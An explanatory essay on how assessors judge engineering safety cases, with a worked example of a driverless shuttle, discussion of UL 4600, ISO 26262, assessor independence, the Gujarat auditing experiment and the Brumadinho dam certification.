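# Judging whether a safety case is acceptable: objectivity and strength of evidence

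## What a safety case is, and why accepting it differs from checking compliance

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Companies and public bodies write safety cases for nuclear plants, offshore platforms, railway signalling, medical pumps and military aircraft, and more recently for driverless vehicles. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the practice to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988, which led to recommendations that operators argue explicitly for the safety of their systems. "Assurance case" is the wider term for an argument of the same form about any property, such as security or availability.

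Before the system goes into use, somebody has to decide whether the case justifies its top claim ("this is safe enough") well enough to permit the stated use. Accepting the case on this basis differs from checking compliance, in which an inspector compares a system with the requirements of a named standard. The two draw on much of the same paperwork, but a system can meet the standard without having an acceptable safety case, and vice versa.

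### Claims, evidence and the step between them

*The future of goal-based assurance cases* (Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and argument. A claim is a statement that can be true or false. Evidence is an observation, test result, analysis or record offered to support a claim, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the two. In all but the smallest cases, these parts form a hierarchy. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) describes how each step of the argument justifies one local claim with evidence, narrower claims, or both. The narrower claims are justified in the same way, until only evidence remains.

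Take an invented example. A company wants to run a driverless shuttle on a fixed route. Its safety case contains the claim that the shuttle fails to yield to a pedestrian in its path in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters. A full case would make other claims as well, about other vehicles for instance, but this one is enough to work with. The company offers four items of evidence:

- 30,000 simulated encounters, with no failure;
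- 600 track tests, with no failure;
- 3,000 encounters on the road, with no collision but with two interventions by a safety driver, a person who can take over the controls;
- a certificate that the brake controller meets ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles.

All four items are distinct from the claim. The track tests show only how the shuttle performed on a track. Anyone who counts them in favour of the claim assumes that pedestrians on the route will behave roughly as whatever crossed the track did, in similar light and weather, in front of a shuttle with the same software. That may be true, but the 600 results cannot show it, so the company has to give some other reason for believing it.

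The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose account of reasoning shaped how engineers write safety cases, used "warrant" for the general rule that justifies inferring a claim from facts, and "backing" for the support for that rule. Bishop and colleagues explain that the "argument" in their three-part scheme combines the two. For an engineering calculation, the backing might be the experiments that validated the physical law it uses.

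The step needs its own justification because it is almost always inductive. In an inductive argument, true premises make the conclusion more probable but don't guarantee it, as they would in a deductive argument. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), identifies three assertions that people make, often implicitly, when they build an argument: that a set of narrower claims is enough to establish the broader one, that the background material (such as a list of hazards) suits the system and its use, and that an item of evidence is good enough for the claim it supports.

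One of the group's examples is a part that must tolerate certain forces in operation, with stress-test results as the evidence. An assessor can accept every number in the test report and still doubt that this type of stress test can establish the claim, that these particular tests were suitable, or that competent people ran them rigorously. The group recommends that authors address such doubts in a separate "confidence argument", tied to the exact step in doubt. It advises authors to focus on the most important steps, the unusual ones, and those in which confidence is hard to establish, rather than write a confidence argument for every step.

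In practice, many safety cases link their evidence to their claims only weakly. Bishop and colleagues, who both write and assess safety cases, report that they often find this link tenuous in software cases.

### Who writes the case, who judges it and who relies on it

The organisation that develops or operates a system usually writes its safety case. In Australia, for example, the operator of an offshore petroleum facility must submit the safety case to the national regulator, and may not build, run, modify or decommission the facility without a case in force for that stage. In Great Britain, a company may not convey gas through the supply network until the Health and Safety Executive has formally accepted its case. This arrangement puts the burden of proof on the developer. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by an expert committee of the US National Research Council, likewise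 presumes software "guilty until proven innocent".

The assessor is the person or body that judges the case. It may be a regulator, a certification body or a specialist hired by the developer or customer, and it should be free of pressure to reach a particular finding. Others rely on its judgment, mostly without reading the case themselves. They may include manufacturers who build the system into something larger, operators who run it, and members of the public who ride in it or cross the road in front of it.

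The National Research Council suggests as a rule of thumb that reviewing a case should cost at most a tenth of what it cost to construct. The computer scientist Daniel Jackson (2009), in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, adds that the argument should contain no holes for the certifier to fill. An assessor who supplies a missing step from her own knowledge is helping to write the case she is supposed to judge. Jackson also says that the author should list any unjustified assumption and who will be responsible for it.

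### Meeting the standard and justifying the claim

An assessor can ask whether a system meets a standard's requirements, or whether its safety case justifies the top claim. To check compliance, she goes through the standard clause by clause and looks for evidence that the developer satisfied each one. To judge the claim, she goes through the hazards and asks for each what could cause harm, what prevents it, and how anyone knows. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group wants authors to argue "conformance" (its word for compliance) and risk separately, because mixing them produces long documents in which the link to the hazards is lost. It also states that a demonstration of conformance is "never, in itself, sufficient" for a compelling case, though it is often a necessary part of one.

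According to Bishop and colleagues, engineers used to treat compliance with accepted practice as proof of adequate safety. They grant that this worked well in stable fields, where long experience supported the practice. It works less well in fast-moving fields because standards are based on what went wrong in earlier systems.

An accident at Warsaw airport in 1993 shows how a component can meet its requirement while its safety case would deserve rejection. An Airbus A320 had an interlock to stop the pilot from engaging reverse thrust in the air. In Jackson's account, which he says is simplified, the software was required to disable reverse thrust unless it received pulses from turning wheels. There was water on the runway that day, so the aircraft aquaplaned and its wheels did not turn. The software disabled reverse thrust, as required, and the aircraft overran the runway.

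Suppose a safety case for this interlock had claimed that reverse thrust is available whenever the aircraft is on the ground, and had cited a flawless demonstration that the software met its requirement. The claim would have been false despite this true evidence, which supported it only on the unexamined assumption that an aircraft on the ground has turning wheels. A check of the code against its requirement would still have passed the software.

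This case is not unusual. Jackson cites a study by Donald MacKenzie of fatal accidents attributed to software problems, in which coding errors were a cause only 3% of the time. Mistakes in requirements and usability were far more common. DO-178C, the document that governs software on commercial aircraft, has the same limit. It sets 71 objectives for the most critical software, but Rushby notes that some aircraft incidents have come from faulty requirements for systems that software implements, and that these fall outside its remit.

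The opposite situation arises in nuclear power. *The role of certification in the safety demonstration of COTS EDDs* deals with embedded digital devices that plants buy off the shelf, which often were not developed to nuclear standards. An operator who checked only compliance would have to reject such a device, but a safety case might still justify its use. For a bought component such as a smart sensor, Bishop and colleagues list the claims to establish: that the device behaves correctly against its published specification, that it is accurate, timely and reliable, and that its ways of failing are known. Within the plant, it must also suit the application and not interfere with other components. With good evidence for each claim, the case can be sound even though the device never met the nuclear standard.

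Anyone who departs from a standard must argue for what the standard would have supplied. DO-178C permits "alternative methods" if the applicant gives a rationale for why they meet the objectives. Rushby points out that few applicants find this easy because DO-178C contains no explicit rationale for its own methods, so applicants have nothing to compare an alternative against.

### What UL 4600 requires, and what it leaves open

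Some standards cover the safety case itself, and UL 4600 is the main example for driverless vehicles. Underwriters Laboratories (2020), which published the first edition that April, described it as a standard for autonomous products that operate without a human driver supervising them. UL 4600 requires a safety argument and lists topics that the developer must address, including risk analysis, safety-relevant parts of the design process, testing, the qualification of software tools, validation of the autonomous functions, data integrity, and the vehicle's interaction with people who are not driving it. It does not require any particular technology. Philip Koopman, the autonomous-vehicle safety specialist who led its development with Underwriters Laboratories, described it as requirements and past safety lessons that inform what goes into a safety case.

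Underwriters Laboratories states that UL 4600 defines no performance or pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk, does not cover road testing, and sets no requirements for the ethics of the decision to release a product. The shuttle's figure of 1 in 10,000 therefore has to come from elsewhere, and nothing in UL 4600 would by itself rule out a claim of 1 in 1,000. The company has to propose and justify a figure, and the assessor (or the authority she works for) has to decide whether it is tolerable on that route.

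Conformity with UL 4600 still helps. A developer who has worked through its topics is less likely to have forgotten one, and the assessor has a list of what the case should contain. She still has to judge whether the argument under each heading is good.

ISO 26262, the standard on the shuttle's certificate, also calls for a safety case, but a narrower one. It covers functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. According to the text that the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group reproduces, the case should argue that the developer has achieved functional safety and should progressively compile the "work products" of development, such as plans, analyses and test reports. A developer who only compiles these work products gives readers good material for checking compliance but leaves them to work out the safety argument themselves.

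### Compliance as an item of evidence

A safety case can include compliance as evidence, alongside tests and analyses. Bishop and colleagues treat compliance as one of three ways to justify a system, along with making explicit claims about its behaviour and investigating its known vulnerabilities, and they expect safety cases to combine these approaches. Other things being equal, they prefer deterministic arguments, such as a proof, to statistical ones, and prefer both to arguments from compliance, whose link to safety is indirect.

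A certificate saves the assessor work because somebody else has already looked at the evidence. How far she can rely on their result depends on details that the first page of the certificate may not show. The ISA Working Group's *Assessment of Safety-Related Compliance Claims (SRCC)* (2014), guidance from a group supported by four British professional bodies, warns that the word "certificate" is used loosely for anything from a data sheet or an informal letter to the product of a formally accredited scheme. Most of the checks in the following table come from that guidance; the one on tailoring draws on the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group.

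| Check | What the assessor finds out | For the shuttle's brake certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which functions, hardware, software and operating modes the certificate covers | Does it cover the controller's software as well as its electronics? |
| Edition | The year, parts and clauses of the standard that the issuer applied | Which edition and which parts of ISO 26262? |
| Tailoring | Which requirements the developer adapted or left out, and why | Did the developer drop an activity that matters for emergency braking? |
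| Item | Whether the model and revision match the item in use | Does the shuttle carry this controller, at this revision? |
| Use and environment | What the issuer assumed about the application, the safe state, the surroundings and maintenance | Did the issuer assume a human driver who could respond to a fault? |
| Issuer and validity | Who issued the document, how independent and competent they are, and whether it is genuine and current | Did the controller's own maker issue it? Is it still in force? |

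The check on use and environment can catch problems that are easy to miss. In the ISA Working Group's example, a valve used for shut-off normally stands open and must close quickly, and also close when power fails, to be safe, whereas one used for venting normally stands shut and must open. A certificate that assumes one of these safe states provides little support for the other use, even if the valve, the standard and the issuer are identical. The entry about a human driver raises a similar problem. Traditional vehicle safety practice relies on a person to act when something fails, and the shuttle has no such person once the safety driver leaves.

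Tailoring also calls for judgement, because ISO 26262 lets an organisation adapt the safety lifecycle under stated rules. A developer may have good reasons to do so. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns, however, that a developer can meet the letter of a standard but miss its intent, or use a standard outside the context it was written for. An assessor therefore asks for the developer's interpretation of each contested requirement as well as the statement that the system meets it.

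All of these checks can succeed without establishing the most important thing, the link between the standard and the hazard. The hazard is that the shuttle hits someone because it did not yield. For the shuttle to yield, its sensors must pick up the pedestrian, its software must recognise a person in its path and decide to brake, the controller must apply the brakes, and the tyres must grip. The certificate concerns only the controller. If the software mistakes a person in a dark coat for a shadow and never sends a command to brake, the controller has not malfunctioned and still complies with ISO 26262. The certificate can support the narrow claim that the controller brakes when it receives the command. It gives almost no information about how often the command fails to come, and the claim of 1 in 10,000 also depends on that.

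### Jackson's objection to process evidence

Most compliance evidence is about process. The argument is that the developer followed certain practices, so the product is probably good. Jackson (2013), in *5 criteria for credibility*, rejects this inference. He gives examples of statements common in safety cases, such as that the developer built the system using IEC 61508 (a general standard for functional safety) or that the quality department reviewed the requirements. He calls these arguments by "delegation" and gives them minimal credibility. He thinks they may be enough for a consumer, but a producer should be able to say something about the product itself.

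Jackson gives his reasons more fully in the 2009 article and in the report of the National Research Council committee, which he chaired. Process evidence would be strong if data showed that particular practices lead to particular failure rates. American agencies record fatal car accidents and study how models and safety devices perform, so researchers can connect design features with risk, but Jackson found almost no such data for software. The comparison with factory quality control also fails, because a production line makes the same thing over and over, so a sample supports conclusions about the rest, whereas software engineers rarely build the same thing twice. The committee accepted that better process can lead to better software, but judged the correlation too weak to serve as evidence of dependability. Some schemes imply that the practices for their highest integrity level give confidence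 in less than one failure per billion hours, and the committee wrote that such claims "have no scientific basis".

Jackson also cites a 2001 case in Panama in which a radiotherapy machine certified by the US Food and Drug Administration gave patients fatal overdoses because its software was badly engineered. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) share the worry in *Software safety*, describing a "large inductive gap" between assurance about the software process and the integrity of the software. *On Software Certification* also remarks that it is odd for regulators to test baby walkers as products but certify pacemakers against generic process standards.

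Aviation shows that a process-heavy regime can coexist with very good results, but it is less clear what produced them. Rushby wrote in 2015 that no serious aircraft incident had been traced to faulty software, in an industry that follows demanding guidelines. The National Research Council committee thought that much of the benefit may come from the safety culture the guidelines induce, with its attention to detail and aversion to risk. Jackson suggests that firms with strict processes attract and reward meticulous people. If so, a newcomer could satisfy every clause and still gain little of what made the record good. Rushby also doubts how far the record applies to new methods and new kinds of system.

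A better reply is that evidence about the product is not enough without evidence about the process. A test result concerns one version of the software, tested on one day by particular people. Jackson recounts that in 2003 officials certified an electronic voting system for an election, but a different version went into the voting booths. Only control over versions and installation could have revealed the discrepancy, however thoroughly the certified version was tested. Bishop and colleagues add that process evidence gives confidence in the validity of test results. Jackson accepts that process is necessary, though not sufficient, and concludes that certifying a system entirely on its product makes no more sense than certifying it entirely on its process.

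There is therefore less disagreement than the slogans suggest, and the assessor has a workable rule. Process evidence is useful when it answers a specific doubt about a specific item of product evidence, but adds little when a developer offers it as a direct reason to believe that the system is safe. The main argument should then be about the design and the hazards. *CERN LHC Machine Protection Assurance Case Argument* (Joyce, Millet and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach for the equipment that protects the Large Hadron Collider, basing its argument on a technical understanding of how the design controls risk instead of on compliance with a standard. The shuttle company could do the same. Records linking the software used in the 600 track tests to the software that will run in passenger service would make those tests stronger evidence, while a second certificate for the brake controller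 would add little support to the claim about pedestrians.

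## Setting up the review: who assesses, who pays and what is fixed beforehand

Someone has to choose an assessor, agree a fee and decide what the assessor may see before anyone reads the shuttle company's test reports. These arrangements can bias the finding however good the evidence is, and they also determine what happens if the assessor finds the safety case unacceptable.

### How an assessor comes to want a particular answer

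In *Independence and Safety*, Koopman imagines an assessor who works for the head of engineering at a robotaxi company. The head of engineering gets a huge bonus if the sign-off comes on time, and has made it clear that an assessor who refuses will be fired and never work in the industry again. The assessor needs the salary for family or health reasons. Appealing to more senior managers would not help, because everyone up to the chief executive needs the launch to unlock the next round of funding. Koopman says that in real life a small fraction of these conditions would probably be enough to corrupt the assessor's independence.

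Some conflicts of interest involve no threat. Koopman gives the example of an assessor whom nobody has told to say yes, but who holds a few million dollars in stock options that become worthless if the company fails to deliver on time. A close friendship with the person whose work is under review can have a similar effect. So can earlier work on the design, because the assessor is then reviewing her own work. Consultants often face this last problem. Koopman says an outside team can help a company prepare for an assessment or carry it out, but loses its independence if it does both.

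An outside firm has less reason to fear dismissal, but it wants the next contract. A developer who dislikes one firm's findings can hire another, so a firm gains business by being known as lenient. Its assessors may also hope to work for the developer later, especially in a field with few employers.

The developer usually also controls the timetable and the documents. Assessment tends to come late, when there is little time to make the changes a negative finding would require. If the documents arrive a week before the launch date, the assessor must either do a shallow review or be blamed for a delay. In Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Koopman says that when an assessor signs off under UL 4600, only "the people in the room" know about it. If refusals are equally private, a company can replace an assessor who won't sign off without anyone outside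 noticing.

### Independence as distance and as incentive

ISO 26262 measures independence by distance within the organisation. In Koopman's summary of its four levels, the reviewer must be a different person from the one who produced the work at I0 and I1, someone independent of the team at I2, and someone independent of the department at I3.

IEC 61508 has a table of minimum levels of independence for assessors, on a scale that extends to assessors from outside the company. The Independent Safety Assurance Working Group's *Code of Practice for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2012) refers to that standard and lists the options as an independent person, an independent department or an independent organisation. More critical systems usually need more independence. Intertek (2026), a company that sells assessments, offers to act as the independent organisation for systems at safety integrity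 level (SIL) 3 and above, on a scale from 1 to 4 that grades how dependable a safety function has to be.

Koopman considers a review independent if the reviewers are technically competent and have "no substantive incentives to stating a particular outcome", apart from their duty to use sound professional judgement. He thinks the ISO 26262 independence levels are a start, but that they assume a traditional car company and ignore what can go wrong in higher management. For example, two separate departments may both report to an executive whose bonus depends on the launch.

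Suppose the shuttle company has an in-house safety team in its own department. The team meets I3, the highest independence level in ISO 26262. Under IEC 61508 it would count as an independent department, which is not enough where the standard requires an independent organisation. Neither scale covers the facts that decide whether the team passes Koopman's test. It fails if its members hold stock options and the chief executive can dismiss them, but comes much closer to passing if they have fixed salaries and only the board's safety committee can remove them.

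Now suppose the company hires an outside firm that earns 40% of its income from the company and hopes to assess the next model. The firm meets every level of distance in both standards but clearly fails Koopman's test. The in-house team with protected jobs might well give a more honest answer.

Anyone can check an assessor's organisational distance by reading an organisation chart and a contract, but incentives stay hidden unless people disclose them. A sensible rule is to treat the level of independence the standard requires as a minimum and then ask about money, jobs and past work.

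Koopman's definition has its own difficulties. Every paid assessor has some incentive, so the definition depends heavily on how "substantive" is interpreted. Incentives can also favour refusal, as when an official will be blamed for an accident but not for a useless delay. The definition combines bias with lack of expertise, although a biased expert needs different terms of employment and an honest novice needs an expert colleague. The code of practice has separate requirements for independence and competence, which is more practical for anyone drawing up a contract.

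### Independence against knowledge of the system

Reviewers who are independent of the developer usually know less about the system. The shuttle company's own safety team knows which tests the engineers repeated, which junction on the route causes trouble and which parts of the software changed last month, while an outsider starts without this knowledge. Koopman warns that technical experts can easily tell a story that a less expert reviewer can't fault. He describes a review board whose members know operational safety well but machine learning only superficially, and suggests that readers look up the boards of robotaxi companies to see whether any essential skill is missing altogether.

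UL 4600 allows the independent assessor to be an employee of the company, though Koopman encourages using a third party such as Lloyd's Register or one of the TÜV inspection firms. An employee may know the system better than an outsider could learn it in the time available, especially if the design is novel. That is a stronger reason to involve insiders in the review than to let them decide its outcome. An outside assessor can interview the safety team, ask where its members would look for trouble, and read its old objections. The review then draws on what insiders know but leaves the judgment to someone whose income does not depend on the launch.

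Outsiders can also recruit specialists to fill gaps in their knowledge. Under the code, the team should be competent as a whole and work under one lead assessor, because one person is unlikely to be competent to assess a complex system alone. The independence requirement covers everyone involved, including subcontractors, so the team cannot borrow an engineer from the developer. This requirement can be hard to meet in a new field, where most of the people who understand the technology have worked for one of the developers. The team may realistically have to use a specialist with a disclosed past connection, who advises on one topic and has no say in the overall finding.

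### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how payment affects assessors comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants must submit a yearly report from a private auditor, and each plant had long chosen and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement over two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

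Under the existing system, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off any that filed inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these safeguards, plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. The researchers inferred that auditors often did not take all the measurements they reported.

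The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, about half of which the researchers assigned at random to the new arrangement. It changed the auditors' position in several ways at once:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor;
- a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit;
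- engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure the same pollutants at the same places, repeating a random 20% of the readings (the "back-checks");
- in the second year, pay depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

The researchers also ran back-checks at some of the plants under the old arrangement, without telling the auditors. In these checks, 56% of pollution readings were within the legal limit, whereas the auditors had reported about 85%. The false readings clustered just under the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings.

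Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by 80%, from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some firms audited plants under the old and new terms at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. The false reports therefore did not come merely from a few dishonest firms, and choosing more honest auditors would not have been enough to prevent them.

Plants under the new arrangement also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The reduction was clear for water pollution but not for air, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties.

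The experiment tested the parts of the reform together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this part had its own effect.

### How far Gujarat carries over to safety cases

Duflo and her colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. But a safety case has the same conflict of interest when the developer chooses the assessor, pays the fee and receives the report. The experiment gives a good reason to have someone other than the developer choose and pay the assessor, though it gives no basis for predicting that false approvals would fall by 80%.

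The back-checks are the hardest part to transfer to safety cases. A second team could sample the same chimney a few days later and compare the two numbers, but no instrument measures whether a safety case justifies its claim. A second assessor can still repeat the parts that can be checked. For the shuttle, she could rerun a random sample of the 600 track tests, recompute the failure rates and trace some of the results to the software version that produced them. Where two assessors disagree about the argument itself, neither reading is the true one, but the disagreement shows which parts of the argument to examine.

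Paying assessors for accuracy is also difficult, because nobody knows for years whether they were right to accept a claim of 1 failure in 10,000 encounters. Paying them per fault found would reward reporting trivial faults, which the code of practice already warns against because they distract from the important ones.

Random assignment worked in Gujarat because dozens of certified firms could take the same standard measurements. Few firms can assess a driverless shuttle, so a random draw from a general list could select an unqualified one. A public authority could instead draw from a short list of qualified firms or choose the assessor itself. Either way, the main benefit of random assignment would remain, because the developer could not dismiss the assessor for an unwelcome finding.

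The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that enforced the rules. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants. An assessor who honestly rejects a safety case will change little if the company is still allowed to launch.

### The Brumadinho stability declaration

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding mining waste collapsed at the Córrego do Feijão iron ore mine in Brumadinho, Brazil. It killed 272 people, counting two unborn children. Four months earlier, the Brazilian subsidiary of the German inspection company TÜV SÜD had declared the dam stable. Such a declaration is compulsory twice a year, and operations must stop without it, according to iG's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026). Vale, the mining company that ran the site, therefore had a strong interest in the dam being declared stable.

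Prosecutors in the state of Minas Gerais accuse the subsidiary of issuing a false report. According to iG, internal emails of May 2018 suggest that Brazilian staff and a German manager knew of the instability and gave in to pressure from Vale. Relatives of the dead, who are suing TÜV SÜD in Munich, cite documents from the same month. Estado de Minas' *Brumadinho* (2026) reports that employees warned in these documents that the company could lose its contracts with Vale if it refused to certify the dam.

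TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. It says that qualified engineers in Brazil issued the declarations in line with the law and technical standards, and that the German parent company took no part. It also says that the dam was stable at the time, that an official inspection in November 2018 found no safety problem, and that nobody has conclusively shown that the certification caused the collapse.

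TÜV SÜD's responsibility was still undecided in early December 2026. The civil court in Munich began three days of witness hearings on 2 December, in a suit for about 600 million euros, and iG expects no ruling before 2027. The first witness, a Brazilian engineer who faces criminal proceedings at home, testified that he had not discussed technical questions with his German colleague, according to dpa's *270 Tote bei Dammbruch in Brasilien*.

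In Brazil, criminal hearings began in February 2026 and should last until May 2027, after which the judge may send the case to a jury. Eleven former Vale staff and four TÜV SÜD employees could face trial, and in April the Superior Court of Justice reopened the case against Vale's former chief executive (Agência Brasil, 2026). Munich prosecutors have investigated a German manager since 2019 without bringing charges. The limitation period ends in January 2029, and each month without charges leaves a court less time to decide the case, according to *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*, a statement by ECCHR, a human rights group that supported the criminal complaint.

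The allegation of commercial pressure is therefore unproven. But the arrangement was poor even if everyone behaved well. The client could award or withhold further work, and would have had to halt operations if the certifier had refused certification. If the prosecutors are reading the emails correctly, the certifier's staff saw the conflict clearly and had no protected way to act on it.

### Terms of appointment

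Most of the remedies belong in the contract, because an assessor has little bargaining power once the review has started. Several come from the code of practice. Others go beyond what the code requires and follow from Koopman's examples and from Gujarat.

**Disclosure and recusal.** Each team member discloses in writing any shareholding, past work for the developer, close relationship or pending job application, and states the basis for their competence. UL 4600 requires disclosure of both conflicts and competence, and for life-critical systems it also requires an outside body to accredit the assessor's independence. Under the code, the assessor continues to watch for new conflicts and reports them in writing. Disclosure alone does not remove a conflict, so the contract should list the conflicts that disqualify an assessor. For the shuttle, anyone who holds the company's shares or helped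 design the braking or perception software would take no part. A specialist who once advised the company on an unrelated vehicle might stay, with that work disclosed in the report.

**Limits on advice.** When developers ask what would satisfy the assessor, the code allows her to explain how to interpret a standard or describe good practice in general, but she should not recommend a particular design option or a specific way to reduce a hazard. If she tells the shuttle company to add a second lidar sensor, for example, she later has to assess her own recommendation.

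The town that licenses the route could choose the assessor and collect the fee from the company in advance. The fee should be the same whatever the finding and, as the Gujarat prices show, it has to be high enough to cover a proper review. Where no authority can do this, the company's board can at least choose the assessor itself, rather than leaving the choice to the managers responsible for the launch. This is a weaker protection because the board wants the launch too.

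The assessor needs the right to see the test logs, including those for failed and abandoned tests, to talk to engineers without their managers present, and to ask for a test to be repeated. The contract should also set dates for delivering documents. If the company delivers late, the review ends later. If it refuses access, the assessor reports the refusal and treats the affected claim as unsupported.

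Neither the developer nor the assessor's employer should be able to remove her because of a finding. The code warns of pressure from both. The contract can limit dismissal to stated causes, such as incompetence or breach of confidence, and require the appointing authority to agree. For an in-house assessor, the protection must also cover pay and promotion.

**Reporting and dissent.** The Independent Safety Assurance Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016) allows the client to comment on a draft report but not to veto it or demand changes. Under the code, if the developer rejects a judgement about safety, the assessor should explain the implications to those responsible for the system's safety and, where appropriate, to the safety authority. The code does not give the assessor a right to publish. Such a right would help people who cross the road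 in front of the shuttle and have no access to the authority's files. Developers can reasonably object that a report may reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses, so the contract can allow them to remove listed details of that kind, but not the finding, the reasons or any minority opinion.

The contract must also specify what happens if the assessor refuses to approve the safety case. Koopman asks whether a refusal vetoes the release, creates a list of problems to fix first, or is a suggestion that management may ignore. He favours making a positive assessment a condition of release, because pressure to meet the release date then becomes pressure to pass the assessment. But the assessor also comes under that pressure, so the rule is safe only if her fee and her job do not depend on the result.

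### Planning the assessment

Under the 2016 guidance, the assessor first understands the system and how much harm it could do, then decides how rigorous the review must be, and then writes the plan. Next she assesses the argument, the evidence and the judgements that the remaining risk is acceptable. She then reports and closes out the issues she raised. The plan covers the team's competence and how to fill gaps in it, when reports are due, how to raise urgent concerns with someone above the usual contact, and what the assessor needs from the client and when. It also names the version of the safety case that she will judge. She may comment on drafts, but her finding applies to the final version.

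The rigour of the review should match the risk, which the guidance defines by the greatest harm the system could do and the likelihood that the safety case contains serious errors. The risk figure in the case itself is not a sound basis for setting the rigour, because an assessor who relies on a wrongly low figure will review the case lightly and miss the error. The guidance bases the likelihood of errors on novel technology, complexity, weak safety management and a history of poor safety cases. Experience can lower or raise that likelihood, since developers who are new to a kind of system make mistakes through unfamiliarity, but those who have built many may become complacent.

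Rigour consists of coverage, which is how many strands of the argument the assessor examines, and depth, which is how far she follows each one towards the raw evidence. Both can vary within one case. The next table applies some of the lighter and heavier methods from the guidance to the shuttle.

| What the assessor examines | Lighter method | Heavier method | Choice for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
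| Completeness of the hazard list | Informal assessment | Structured analysis of completeness and correctness | Heavier: nobody will test for a type of encounter that is missing from the list |
| Tests | Check that the results are plausible | Assess applicability, coverage, method, conduct and results | Heavier for the track and road results |
| Validity of evidence | Check for plausibility | Compare with independent data from the specific environment | Heavier for the simulation: compare its pedestrians with people filmed on the route |
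| Calculations | Check for plausibility | Repeat them, use a different method and vary the assumptions | Heavier: repeating the failure rates costs little |
| Safety management | Informal walk-through | Analyse the processes, including how they could fail | Lighter at first, and heavier if the software records do not match |

The assessor decides how deep the review will go based on what would satisfy her, before she knows how much the developer has supplied. If the plan calls for the individual logs behind the 3,000 road encounters and the case contains only a summary, then under the guidance the missing detail counts as a weakness in the case and does not by itself justify a shallower review. But the plan should let her examine the evidence more deeply if she finds something unexpected, since weak evidence in one place may make other evidence more important.

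### Thresholds fixed before the results

The certification of the Brumadinho dam rested on a safety factor of 1.09, and a technical expert will advise the Munich court on whether that was enough, according to Folhapress' *Ação civil na Alemanha contra empresa ligada a Brumadinho tem novas audiências* (2026). A safety factor is usually the ratio of a structure's strength to the load on it, so a slope with a factor of 1 is on the point of sliding. The claimants say that TÜV SÜD used a lower standard than international practice, and the company says it followed the applicable standards. An independent authority could have decided which standard applied before anyone calculated the dam's safety factor, when the decision did not yet determine whether a mine stayed open.

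The 2016 guidance gives no numerical thresholds, so the assessor has to take them from the law, a standard or the authority that permits the use. It matters that the assessor does this before seeing the results, because someone who has just seen a result of 1.09 finds it easier to argue that a threshold of 1.05 would do.

The shuttle's failure rate on the road depends heavily on what counts as a failure to yield. If the two interventions in 3,000 encounters count, the observed rate is 1 in 1,500, far worse than the claimed 1 in 10,000. If only a collision counts, there were no failures. Both definitions sound reasonable, and anyone who chooses between them after seeing the results is in effect choosing the finding.

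The plan should therefore record at least the following, with a date and a signature:

- the tolerable failure rate on this route, and the confidence that the evidence must give;
- what counts as an encounter and as a failure, including how to treat interventions;
- which software version the results must come from, and what happens to earlier results after a change;
- which weaknesses would lead to rejection whatever the other results show;
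- what the assessor may recommend. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019) gives the options as acceptance, qualified acceptance and rejection.

A workable rule is to count each intervention as a failure unless a replay shows that the shuttle would have stopped in time. The plan should also specify the replay method, or people will argue about that instead.

The shuttle company has already seen its results, so any threshold it proposes now is not blind, even if the assessor has not seen them. The town should base the tolerable rate on how much risk people on the route ought to bear, without looking at the company's figures. The town can change a threshold that turns out to be badly chosen, perhaps because it ignores a type of encounter nobody had thought of. The report should then give both thresholds, the reason for the change and the finding under each.

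A fixed threshold also gives people a number to aim at. In Gujarat the legal limits were known in advance, and auditors reported figures just below them. An assessor who receives a result slightly better than the threshold should look at how the company produced it, and repeat part of the measurement if she can.

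## Finding and countering bias in how the case was built

The people who write a safety case usually believe that their system is safe. They may have worked on it for years, and they now have to explain that belief to somebody else. This leaves them open to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Even an honest engineer who believes that the shuttle yields to pedestrians may accept a test run in which it yields, but blame faulty test equipment when it doesn't.

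### How an honest case goes wrong

Bias often starts with the order of work. If the shuttle company announces a launch date and then commissions the safety case, the authors begin with the conclusion and look for support at each level below it, which they will almost certainly find. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, calls one product of this an "apologetic" safety case, in which authors who can no longer change the design make excuses for it. The English judge Charles Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, quotes the typical wording: "X doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because..." An assessor can check earlier drafts for this problem. If no claim became weaker and no finding changed the design, the authors were probably not testing their claims.

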